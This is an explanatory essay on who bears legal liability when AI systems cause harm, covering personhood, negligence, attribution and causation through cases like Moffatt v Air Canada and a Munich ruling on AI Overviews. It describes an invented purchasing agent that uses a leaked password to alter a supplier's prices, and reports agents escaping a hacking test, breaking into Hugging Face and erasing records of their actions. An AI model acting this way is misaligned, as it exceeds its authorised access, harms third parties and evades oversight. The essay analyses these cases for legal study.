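# Legal responsibility for harms caused by AI systems: human causation, guilty minds, insanity and legal personhood

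## How the law decides who answers for a harm

When an AI system causes harm, for example by giving ruinous advice or deleting a firm's records, courts may have to decide which person or company must pay for it, and sometimes whether someone has committed a crime. Few legal rules deal specifically with AI, so lawyers mostly work from older rules about contracts, negligence, defective goods and crime, which judges and legislators wrote with human beings and companies in mind.

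The AI system is never the defendant. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems there have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, and anyone seeking redress has to find a person or company to hold accountable. Claimants in the United States and the European Union are in the same position.

Sometimes the person responsible is easy to find. In 2024 New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity to advise people who run businesses, and some of its answers were badly wrong, including that owners could take a cut of their workers' tips or fire staff for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but the Harvard researchers interviewed for Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems* (2026) consider this kind of case fairly manageable because the system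 has a clear owner. Cases are harder when the system takes actions as well as answering questions, and when several firms helped build it.

### Persons, things, rights and duties

Lawyers traditionally divide the world into persons and things. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties. Everything else is a thing, which persons can usually own, use and sell. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls this the orthodox view and thinks it is too simple, but it is a good enough starting point. Every human being is a legal person from birth. So is a company, which can own a warehouse, sign a contract and face a lawsuit in its own name. A legal person therefore need not have a mind or matter morally. *Legal subject*, a glossary entry from the computational law research project COHUBICOL, compares the status to an avatar through which a human being or an organisation plays a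 role in the legal system.

In the sense that matters most in lawsuits, a right corresponds to a duty that someone else owes. In Kurki's example, Maria owes Ali money, so she has a duty to pay and he has a right to the payment, which he can enforce or waive. Following the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, Kurki distinguishes this kind of right from a mere liberty. Jane may look into her neighbour's garden, but the neighbour has no duty to let her and can put up a tall fence.

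Having legal rights does not always bring legal responsibility. A baby can own property, and a representative can sue in the baby's name over an injury, but no court will hold the baby responsible for damage it causes.

### Compensation and punishment

A civil claim is a dispute over whether one party must compensate another for a loss. In a prosecution, the state brings a case over an offence against society as a whole, and a conviction leads to punishment, such as a fine or prison. The University of Texas' *Differences between Civil and Criminal Trials* makes the same distinction and adds that the two also differ in how strong the evidence must be, the difference that most often changes the result.

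In a civil case the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this the preponderance of the evidence and English lawyers the balance of probabilities. In a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and English judges tell jurors that they must be "sure". Neither formula includes a number. The lawyer in UW Law's *Three-Minute Legal Talks* describes the civil standard as more or less an invitation to jurors to go with their gut. Zander, in *Reasonable doubt*, wants an expert committee to advise whether courts could give criminal juries more help.

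One event can lead to both a civil and a criminal case, with different results. Suppose the evidence shows that a factory manager probably knew a machine was dangerous, but leaves reasonable doubt. An injured worker may win compensation on that evidence while a jury acquits the manager.

### Fault, strict liability and the guilty mind

If the two sides in a civil dispute have a contract, lawyers look there first, because the parties may have agreed in advance who will pay if something fails. If no contract settles the matter, the main route is a negligence claim. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A van driver who runs a red light while reading a text message and hits a cyclist is negligent under this test. A driver who hits the cyclist during a sudden first heart attack probably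 is not, even if the injuries are just as bad.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes two American forms. Commercial sellers are liable for injuries from defective products, and people who engage in abnormally dangerous activities are liable for the foreseeable harm that follows, however careful they were. Under a related rule, vicarious liability (in the United States, often called *respondeat superior*), employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. This rule requires wrongdoing by an employee but not by the employer.

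Most crimes have an act element and a mental element. The act element is what the defendant did or failed to do, together with any result that the offence requires, such as a death. The mental element, or mens rea, is the state of mind that the offence requires, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. In the Law Commission's example, a witness who gives false evidence has not committed perjury unless she knew or believed that it was false. For most serious crimes, the jury has to decide what the defendant had in mind, whereas in a negligence claim the court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

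### Developers, deployers, users and AI agents

The developer is the firm that makes an AI system, the deployer is the firm that puts it to use, and the user is the individual who gives it instructions. Real supply chains are often longer. In one of the Law Commission's examples, a healthcare provider orders a diagnostic tool from a contractor. The contractor takes a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on) from a second firm and trains it further on medical data that a third firm helped to prepare. A fourth firm writes the surrounding software. A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis may struggle to find out which of these organisations made the mistake, and they may all be in different countries.

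An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running code, in pursuit of a goal that someone gave it. A system that finds a hotel, books it and pays for it is an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends one is not. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, also centres its description of agents on the ability to plan and then act on real systems. When NIST launched a programme of agent standards in early 2026, it noted that agents could already work alone for hours and shop for goods.

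"Agent" also has an older legal meaning. In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and can make commitments on the principal's behalf, as a company's buyer does when she signs an order. Both must be persons, so software does not qualify. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think that agency law is still a good guide to what can go wrong, because AI agents raise the same old questions about who authorised what. But they would not try to manage software with the incentives and penalties that work on employees. They rely partly on technical limits, since a seller can decide which operations its system accepts from outside software and, for example, let an agent only place orders.

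### The purchasing agent

In this invented case, those controls fail. A food wholesaler runs a purchasing agent that it built on another firm's model. On a Friday afternoon an employee tells the agent to get the lowest price on 2,000 cases of olive oil, then goes home. The agent compares several suppliers. Unasked, it then uses a maintenance password that one supplier had left in an old help file to enter that supplier's ordering system and cut the price of a case from $60 to $40. It places the wholesaler's order. Other customers also buy at the new price over the weekend, and by Monday the supplier has shipped 10,000 cases at $20 below the proper price, losing $200,000. The wholesaler's order accounts for only $40,000 of that, so the supplier cannot recover its full loss just by getting the wholesaler to pay the proper price.

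The story is plausible. Desai and Riedl cite a *Washington Post* columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and in July 2026, as Farrar reports, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a security test broke into the platform Hugging Face. In harms of this type, as Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI*, the user does not fully choose the harmful path and the developer does not specifically foresee it. This makes the case awkward for a court, and each possible defendant can use it in their defense.

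The employee would say that she gave an ordinary instruction to buy something cheaply. A user can foresee the steps that a task normally involves. In an example from *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a person who has an agent send an email can expect it to open the app, write the text and press send. Breaking into a price list is not a normal part of buying olive oil. Her answer would be weaker if the agent had tried something similar the month before and she had ignored it. It would also weaken as more people learned that agents do such things, because users would find it harder to claim surprise.

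The wholesaler would first argue that its employee did nothing wrong. American employers answer for torts (civil wrongs) that employees commit within the scope of their employment, according to the Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, so if the employee committed no tort, the wholesaler is not liable under this rule. In English law, the supplier also cannot simply substitute the AI agent for the employee, because nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, which is not a legal person. This is how the law firm Burges Salmon, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement issued in July 2026 by a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The Institute for Law & AI thinks American courts could plausibly extend the employer's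 rule to AI agents, so the wholesaler's argument is safer in England than in the United States.

The supplier's better argument is that the wholesaler was itself careless. It gave the agent the means to reach other firms' systems, set no limits on what it could do there, and left it running all weekend with nobody watching. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much of the wholesaler's defence would then depend on how broadly a judge describes the act, since "misusing access to another firm's computer" sounds much easier to foresee than "rewriting a supplier's price list".

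The developer would argue that it sells a general-purpose model and had no part in deploying it as a buyer. The taskforce gives that argument some weight. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), firms that make narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care, while those that make general models are less exposed when the harm comes from an unforeseeable or poorly tested use further down the chain. The developer's contract may also require the wholesaler to do the testing, a practice described in the law firm Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). That clause matters between the developer and the wholesaler, but it would not normally stop the supplier, which never signed it, from suing either of them. The developer could also argue that the agent's unexpected conduct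 broke the chain of causation between the developer's work and the loss. Monash Lens' *The rise of the ‘machine defendant’* predicts that AI companies will use this argument.

All the defendants would bring up the password. The supplier's carelessness is not a complete defence, but an English court can reduce the damages to reflect the supplier's share of the blame. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce saw no reason in principle to treat AI harms differently.

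A prosecutor would have more trouble than the supplier. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in both countries, but on these facts nobody at the wholesaler or the developer knew it was happening. Monash Lens describes the resulting defence, which is that the machine carried out the physical part of the offence, whatever the humans had in mind. The remaining candidate is the agent, but it has no money to pay damages and no standing in court.

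All of these defences could succeed. Lawyers call that result a responsibility gap, meaning that there is harm but no one meets the conditions for blame or liability. The Law Commission points out that human conduct also often causes harm without making anyone liable, and says that what matters is whether a particular gap is acceptable. Whether there is a gap in the supplier's case depends on five questions.

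1. Whose act was the change to the price list? Treating an AI system's action as the conduct of a particular person is a legal step of its own, which lawyers call attribution.
2. Who caused the loss? The developer's work and the employee's instruction both came before it, but an intervening act, meaning a later event or decision that breaks the causal link, may let either of them off.
3. Was anyone at fault, and if not, does some form of strict liability apply anyway?
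4. Did anyone have a guilty mind, or does the case end with compensation at most?
5. Could the agent itself be answerable, if legislators chose to make it a legal person?

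## The principle that a person must be behind the act

Asking whose act the price change was assumes that it was some person's act. Lawyers make that assumption whenever an AI system does damage, and the human-causation principle is a label for it. Under this principle, responsibility for what an AI system does must go back to something a person did or failed to do. "Person" includes a company, so the responsible person need not be an individual. The label is descriptive, not a doctrine that a lawyer could cite in court, and it appears in neither the tribunal decision nor the Californian statute described below. Some jurist may have used the phrase, but lawyers normally discuss these issues under separate headings, such as legal personality, attribution, causation and fault.

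The label runs together three claims:

1. Only a legal person can be liable.
2. That person must have done something, or wrongly failed to do something, that the law connects to the harm.
3. "The AI did it" is not a defence in itself.

Requiring a legal person and requiring conduct both make it harder for a claimant to win. Of the three, only the rule against blaming the AI helps the claimant. A court could accept all three and still find nobody liable.

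### Who can be liable, and for what

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026, starts from the claim that only a legal person can be liable. The taskforce's job is to clarify how English law applies to new technology. It is a LawTech UK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

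The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL lists three features of such technology: the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited control over the output. The definition does not depend on the underlying method, so it is not limited to language models.

Although the taskforce defines AI by its autonomy, it does not treat an AI system as an actor in its own right. As Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the argument, an AI system has no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. The Law Commission shares the premise that AI has no legal personality. The premise concerns legal status, not capability, so a much more capable AI would be in the same position until someone changed the law. Several US states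 have instead passed laws that deny AI systems personhood.

The statement is best understood as a prediction, by barristers who specialise in technology, of what English judges will do, and it is not itself law. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, reports that the taskforce warns readers not to rely on it to settle any specific case. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. But very few AI liability cases had reached the courts when the taskforce wrote this one, so judges have had little chance to disagree with it. The statement also covers only harm that nobody set out to cause, and Burges Salmon notes several further exclusions, including data protection, intellectual property and how AI systems form contracts.

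The person behind the act must also have done something wrong. Freshfields reports the taskforce's view that, outside a narrow set of product liability cases, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" if no one is at fault, so the victim bears the loss. California's general rule is similar. In its analysis of a 2025 AI bill, the California Legislature (2025) summarises existing law as making people responsible for injuries they cause on purpose or through a lack of ordinary care or skill.

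Some duties relax this requirement. A hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is "non-delegable", meaning that the hospital answers for a failure even if it chose its contractors carefully. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce added such duties to the final version of its statement. A hospital could therefore be liable for harm from an AI tool even if its decision to use the tool was not careless. The duty is still the hospital's own, and the patient sues the hospital.

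### Blaming the machine

Few defendants have tried to blame an AI system outright. The best-known attempt came from an airline in a Canadian small-claims case.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot stated that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the same answer linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought outward and return tickets for about C$1,640 and applied within the 90 days, but did not receive the reduced fare despite several months of emails. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

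British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether a customer read something on a static page or in a chat window.

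The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's interpretation of a one-line argument, though commentators often treat it as the airline's own. For example, *AI and Liability* (2026), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, puts the words in quotation marks as what Air Canada argued. Read literally, the argument was odder than Rivers's interpretation suggests, because it would also have freed the airline from answering for its human staff.

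For Moffatt's claim of negligent misrepresentation to succeed, Rivers had to find both that the chatbot's words were the airline's and that the airline had been careless. He held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that the right answer was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

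The reasoning is sensible, but the case is weak authority, and other courts do not have to follow it. Rivers decided it without an oral hearing. The customer had no lawyer, and Air Canada, represented by an employee, did not file the contract terms it relied on or give any information about how its chatbot worked. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the decision as an incremental step from older cases in which firms answered for pre-programmed automated tools, which seems right. The decision leaves open how a tribunal would treat a system that does something its owner never designed it to do.

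California's legislators barred the same argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. When someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, the defendant "may not assert" as a defense that "the artificial intelligence ...". The law covers the whole supply chain, down to an individual user. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the bill as barring civil defendants from using this defense. Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

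Under subsection (c) of the same section of the California Civil Code, a defendant may still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". Legislators clarified the bill's effect on these defences in amendments of 2 September 2025, shortly before it passed. A claimant therefore still has to prove a case in the ordinary way. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and sees it as the corollary of an old IBM maxim: if computers make decisions but cannot be accountable, accountability moves to those who build, modify or deploy them.

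The hard part of applying AB 316 will be telling the argument it forbids from those it permits. Suppose a family sues the maker of a chatbot over dangerous medical advice. The firm cannot argue that it should escape liability because the model came up with the advice by itself. It can argue that it tested the model thoroughly, that nobody in the industry had seen a model give such advice, and that the harm was therefore unforeseeable. Much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same, but the permitted argument is about what the firm knew and did, which a court or jury can examine. AB 316 is not a rule of liability, since it removes one defense and creates no new duty.

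### When the machine's words count as the company's own

A court can connect a company with what its AI system did through attribution or causation. In attribution, the court treats the output as the company's own act, like a letter on its notepaper. In causation, the company's act is something earlier, such as releasing a system without testing it, and the claimant has to show that this act led to the output and that the output led to the harm. Rivers attributed the chatbot's words to Air Canada in a couple of sentences. AB 316 deals only with causation, because it stops a defendant from naming the AI as the cause but does not make the AI's output anybody's act.

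The Munich Regional Court I worked through attribution in much more detail in its judgment of 28 May 2026, which concerned the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The claimants were two related publishing companies. When a user typed in the company name, Google's autocomplete offered to add the German word for "scam". On two days in January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to other companies with which they had no connection. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

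Under German law a person who interferes with another's rights can be ordered to stop, even if they were not at fault. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had softened this rule for search engines. An operator that merely helps users find other people's pages has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. In LG München I (2026), Google asked for the same treatment, but the judges refused and held that the overviews were Google's own content.

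The judges gave several reasons for holding Google responsible. The overviews reworded the search results, arranged them under new headings and even advised the reader on what to do. More importantly, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence it and its algorithms. Google could also have compared the overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, but did not do so even after the publishers complained. Finally, if Google were not responsible, nobody would have to answer for statements that were unlawful but not obviously so, because the publishers could not sue websites that had never made the claims.

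Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that, under press law, a newspaper is responsible for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it. They added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court gave less weight to Google's interest in free expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no human held it as a conviction. The overview was therefore Google's own statement when the court assigned responsibility, but it had only a weak claim to protection as Google's opinion. That is harsh on Google, though it is hard to see why a company should get full protection for a belief that nobody holds.

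The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested. It is a preliminary injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The publishers won no damages, for which German law normally requires fault. Two of their requests failed, and together they had to pay a fifth of the court fees. The judges did not decide whether an operator must check an overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained. Google says the overviews "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal. No decision on an appeal had been reported as of early December 2026.

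Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view. In LG Berlin II (2026), it rejected a perfume company's trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search content about imitation fragrances. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court thought that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites, for which the operator supplies only the technical framework. Grünecker, an intellectual property firm, thinks this is closer to how AI search works, and worries that the Munich approach would push operators to suppress too much content.

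The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin judges asked whether a summary was the operator's own commercial communication, while the Munich judges asked whether it was the operator's own factual claim. The Berlin reasoning also fits the Munich facts badly, since a text cannot be a summary of what other websites say if no website says it. American courts have not settled the point. On 24 July 2026 Google lost a bid to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but that only means the case continues.

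The UK taskforce would attribute a chatbot's words to a company that presents the chatbot as speaking for it, adopts the output, or publishes it without adequate oversight. For defamation, Mishcon de Reya reports that the test is whether the company "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company is more likely to meet that test if it checks the output by hand before publishing it, or if it deploys the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. A firm that deploys a chatbot for its customers is likely to be a publisher even if it never checks the output, and Burges Salmon notes that without human review it would lose several common defences.

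### Whose act was the price change?

In the olive oil case, the purchasing agent did two things that a court would probably treat differently. It placed an order for 2,000 cases in the wholesaler's name, which is what the wholesaler had set it up to do, and the supplier reasonably took this as the wholesaler's order. This closely resembles Moffatt, so a court would probably treat the order as the wholesaler's own act. An English court would have to reach that result through general contract law, because the taskforce left contract formation out of its statement. But the order accounts for only $40,000 of the loss.

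The other $160,000 went to customers who bought at the altered price. To recover it by attribution, the supplier would have to show that changing the price list was also the wholesaler's act. This is harder because nobody at the supplier received the change as a message from the wholesaler, as a customer does when reading a company's website. The Munich judges' point about control helps a little, since the wholesaler introduced the agent and chose to run it. But Google had built the AI, run the service and shown the answers to the public, so the judges never had to choose between a developer and a deployer. In the olive oil case, the developer shaped the model and the wholesaler gave it tools and instructions, so neither had the sole influence that Google had.

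Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, mainly because of incentives. If a company is responsible for its human writers, lawyers and doctors but not for the AI systems that replace them, it has a reason to replace them even when the AI is worse. He applies this to shopping agents of the kind Visa and OpenAI are building, and asks who would trust one if Visa did not take responsibility for unwanted purchases. This is a strong argument for holding the wholesaler to its order, but it is less decisive about the price list. If a human buyer had found a supplier's password and used it to rewrite the prices, the wholesaler would have argued that this was not part of the buyer's job. Treating the agent like an employee would raise the same dispute.

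To prove causation, the supplier need not show that the price change was the wholesaler's act. It can rely instead on the fact that people at the wholesaler gave the agent its access and left it unsupervised. Freshfields reports a similar view from the taskforce, that the negligence in many chatbot cases may lie more in human decisions about design, testing and deployment than in the output. This route is harder because the supplier has to prove carelessness and then answer the argument that nobody could have foreseen such a change. But the supplier can also use it against the developer, because a court can examine the developer's choices about training and safeguards in the same way.

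If the supplier sued in California, AB 316 would apply to the employee, the wholesaler and the developer. None of them could argue in their defence that the agent acted by itself. Each could still blame the others, or blame the supplier for leaving the password in a help file. If a jury put 30% of the fault on the supplier, its $200,000 claim would fall to $140,000. The defendants could not ask the jury to put 40% of the fault on the agent and leave that share unpaid. A lawyer might argue that an agent is an "entity" whose fault counts under subsection (c), but this would allow the defence that AB 316 forbids, and a judge would probably reject it.

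### Can a person always be found?

The principle makes a person's conduct a condition of liability, and some harms may not meet that condition. There is nearly always a person somewhere in the history of a harm caused by an AI system, since somebody trained the model, somebody released it, and somebody usually set it running. But that person is not necessarily liable. If everyone in the olive oil case had taken proper care, the supplier would bear its own loss, as it would after an unforeseeable power cut.

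The objection is more troubling in practice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap". The technical standards AI agents use to communicate can establish that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it or on whose authority it acted. Agents from different firms may also cooperate in something unlawful, such as price-fixing, and many employees use agents that their employers have never approved and may not know about.

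The olive oil supplier can trace the intruder because the agent happened to place an order under the wholesaler's name. If the agent had changed the price and then bought elsewhere, the supplier's records might have shown only that someone logged in on a Friday evening with a valid maintenance password.

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person, with the agent's legal limits checked as it acts. They designed this system themselves, and they argue for it mainly from how the standards work, without counting claimants who failed because they could not identify a defendant. They also think existing law is fairly demanding once the person is known. Published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions, so in their view a deployer ought to foresee such harm, and directors ought to know about unapproved use. On this account,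 the gap is mostly a lack of evidence, which record-keeping could narrow without changing who can be liable.

Recent American lawsuits suggest that claimants can often base a claim on a company's own conduct. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The claim treated the company, not its software, as the legal agent. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its AI agents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about safety. These allegations are untested, but they concern decisions made by people at the company and do not depend on treating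 the agents' break-in as OpenAI's own act.

A stronger version of the objection is that judges find a responsible person because they want there to be one. The Munich judges said that the publishers would otherwise have no adequate protection. Freshfields sees a similar concern in the UK taskforce's view of autonomous acts, that nobody might otherwise be responsible for them. The need for a defendant is not by itself a good reason to choose a particular one, but in Munich there were other reasons to choose Google, which offered the service, controlled it and could have checked the overview against its sources. If a court relied on that need to hold a firm liable for something it could not have checked or prevented, it would in effect be imposing strict liability, and legislators might prefer to make that choice openly. The reasoning would be hardest to apply to an agent that copied itself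 and kept running with no owner.

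## Causation when the AI did something nobody foresaw

If the olive oil supplier cannot attribute the price change to the wholesaler, its claim depends on causation. Lawyers distinguish factual causation (whether the harm would have happened anyway) from legal causation (whether the harm is close enough to the conduct for the law to hold the defendant responsible). English lawyers often discuss legal causation as remoteness, and American lawyers call it proximate cause.

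### Would it have happened anyway?

The usual test for factual causation is the "but for" test. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman went to a London hospital vomiting after drinking tea, and the doctor on duty sent him away without examining him. He died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor had been negligent, but the hospital was not liable, because the man would have died even with proper treatment.

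Many things pass the but-for test. The price list would not have changed without the employee's instruction, but it also would not have changed without the developer's model, the wholesaler's decision to leave the agent running, or the password that the supplier left in a help file. Factual causation therefore rules out some defendants but seldom leaves only one.

The test is harder to apply when the complaint is about a missing safeguard, as it usually is with AI, because the supplier has to prove that the safeguard would have worked. If the wholesaler had limited the agent to an approved list of sites, the price change would almost certainly not have happened. But nobody can be sure that telling the agent to respect other firms' systems would have prevented it.

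However, an expert could run the same agent on the same task many times, which is impossible with a human employee. Suppose the agent alters a price in 80 of 1,000 runs without the extra line and in 30 of 1,000 with it. The line would have prevented about 50 of every 80 price changes, or 62.5%, so the supplier would probably win on the civil standard of proof. If the line cut the number only from 80 to 50, it would have prevented 37.5% of them, and the supplier would lose on this point even though the wholesaler had been careless. American courts have used similar arithmetic in claims over toxic substances, where a claimant who relies on statistics alone may have to show that exposure more than doubled the risk.

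The expert would need the original model and a good copy of its surroundings, and the firms being sued usually control both. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that the opacity of AI can make causation hard to prove, but thinks the difficulties are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than in other fields, as Mishcon de Reya reports. That seems right in principle, since courts already decide claims about drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. In practice, though, few claimants would pay for 2,000 reruns and an expert witness to recover $200,000.

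### Human choices that break the chain

The Oxford legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the classic rule on intervening acts in legal causation in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If a free, deliberate and informed human act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm, the law normally treats that act, rather than the defendant's conduct, as the cause. In their fuller statement, the later person must also have meant to produce the harm or to exploit the situation the defendant had created.

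The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, applied the idea in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The judges quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the other man was an adult who knew what he was doing and chose to do it.

An act that is not free does not break the chain of causation. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market. Two stallholders in turn picked it up and threw it on, and it exploded in Scott's face, and he lost an eye. Shepherd was liable because the stallholders had acted to protect themselves. An uninformed act does not break the chain either, which helps the olive oil supplier. Most of its loss came through other customers who bought at $40 a case, but they believed the listed price was genuine, so their decisions would probably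 not relieve the wholesaler of liability.

A defendant whose job was to prevent an act can be liable for the harm it causes, even if the person who did it acted entirely by choice. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped from an island at night while the officers in charge of them were in bed, and damaged a yacht. The boys chose to do this, but the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, because an escape by boat was just what the officers should have guarded against. Under a similar principle in American law, if the risk of someone else's act is what makes the defendant careless, that act does not excuse the defendant.

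### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. AI agents running on those models left the test environment, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had told the models to hack, according to KQED, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. The agents copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

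Accounts of the attack's scale differ. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, describes hundreds of agents and an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. METR, a research institute that investigated independently, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The two durations may cover different stages of the attack. METR's figure is the best one to use because OpenAI, which gave no number in its own report, said it was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

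OpenAI described the agents as having taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody seems to dispute that, but people disagree about how much it matters in law.

### Could an AI's choice break the chain?

The argument that it could starts from how the agents behaved. They coordinated over several days, and some models tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. If human hackers had done the same, few people would say that whoever trained them had caused the break-in. Hart and Honoré's rule also protects people from answering for other people's decisions, and a developer might ask for the same protection because it cannot check every step its model takes for millions of users.

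Hart and Honoré, however, wrote their rule about human beings, and its rationale does not easily apply to AI. It makes sense to stop tracing causation at the burglar because he is responsible and can be punished by a court and sued by the victim. A court that stopped at the AI would leave the victim with no one to sue. It is also doubtful that the agents' conduct was free in the relevant sense, because OpenAI had shaped it. Axios reports that in some training runs OpenAI's models received rewards after getting round obstacles by unintended methods, which the company says can reinforce such behaviour. Since its training may have encouraged the agents' conduct, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the conduct was as independent of the company as a stranger's decision.

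*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) goes further. Kim, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, argues that AI does not cause harm but mediates harm that people cause, and that the real difficulty is that many people contribute to it. Kim warns that talk of autonomous machines can lead courts to miss a causal link between human conduct and an AI's output. Some of the technical argument is dated. Kim describes the supposed decisions of machine learning systems as automated model fitting, which does little to explain how 700 agents cooperated in an attack. But the warning to courts does not depend on that description, because people at OpenAI had decided how to train, test and monitor the agents, however sophisticated the agents were.

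Natural events can also break the chain of causation, which weakens the point about leaving the victim with no one to sue. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian and lightning then strikes the ambulance, the driver is not liable for the harm the lightning causes, even though the pedestrian can sue no one else for it. So a court could accept that an AI's act is not a free choice and still treat it as an extraordinary event that breaks the chain. This is probably the best approach, because the court would not need a theory of machine freedom. It could ask whether the act was the kind of thing that made the defendant's conduct risky. A developer that carelessly failed to contain a hacking agent would be in much the same position as the officers in *Dorset Yacht*, who could not rely on the boys' decision to escape even though the boys were human. California's AB 316 would leave this approach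 open, since defendants may still argue about foreseeability.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

A defendant can be liable in negligence without having foreseen exactly how the harm would come about, but the kind of damage must have been foreseeable. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour, caught fire and badly damaged a wharf. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the ship's charterers were not liable in negligence for the fire because, on the evidence, no reasonable person would have expected that oil to burn on water.

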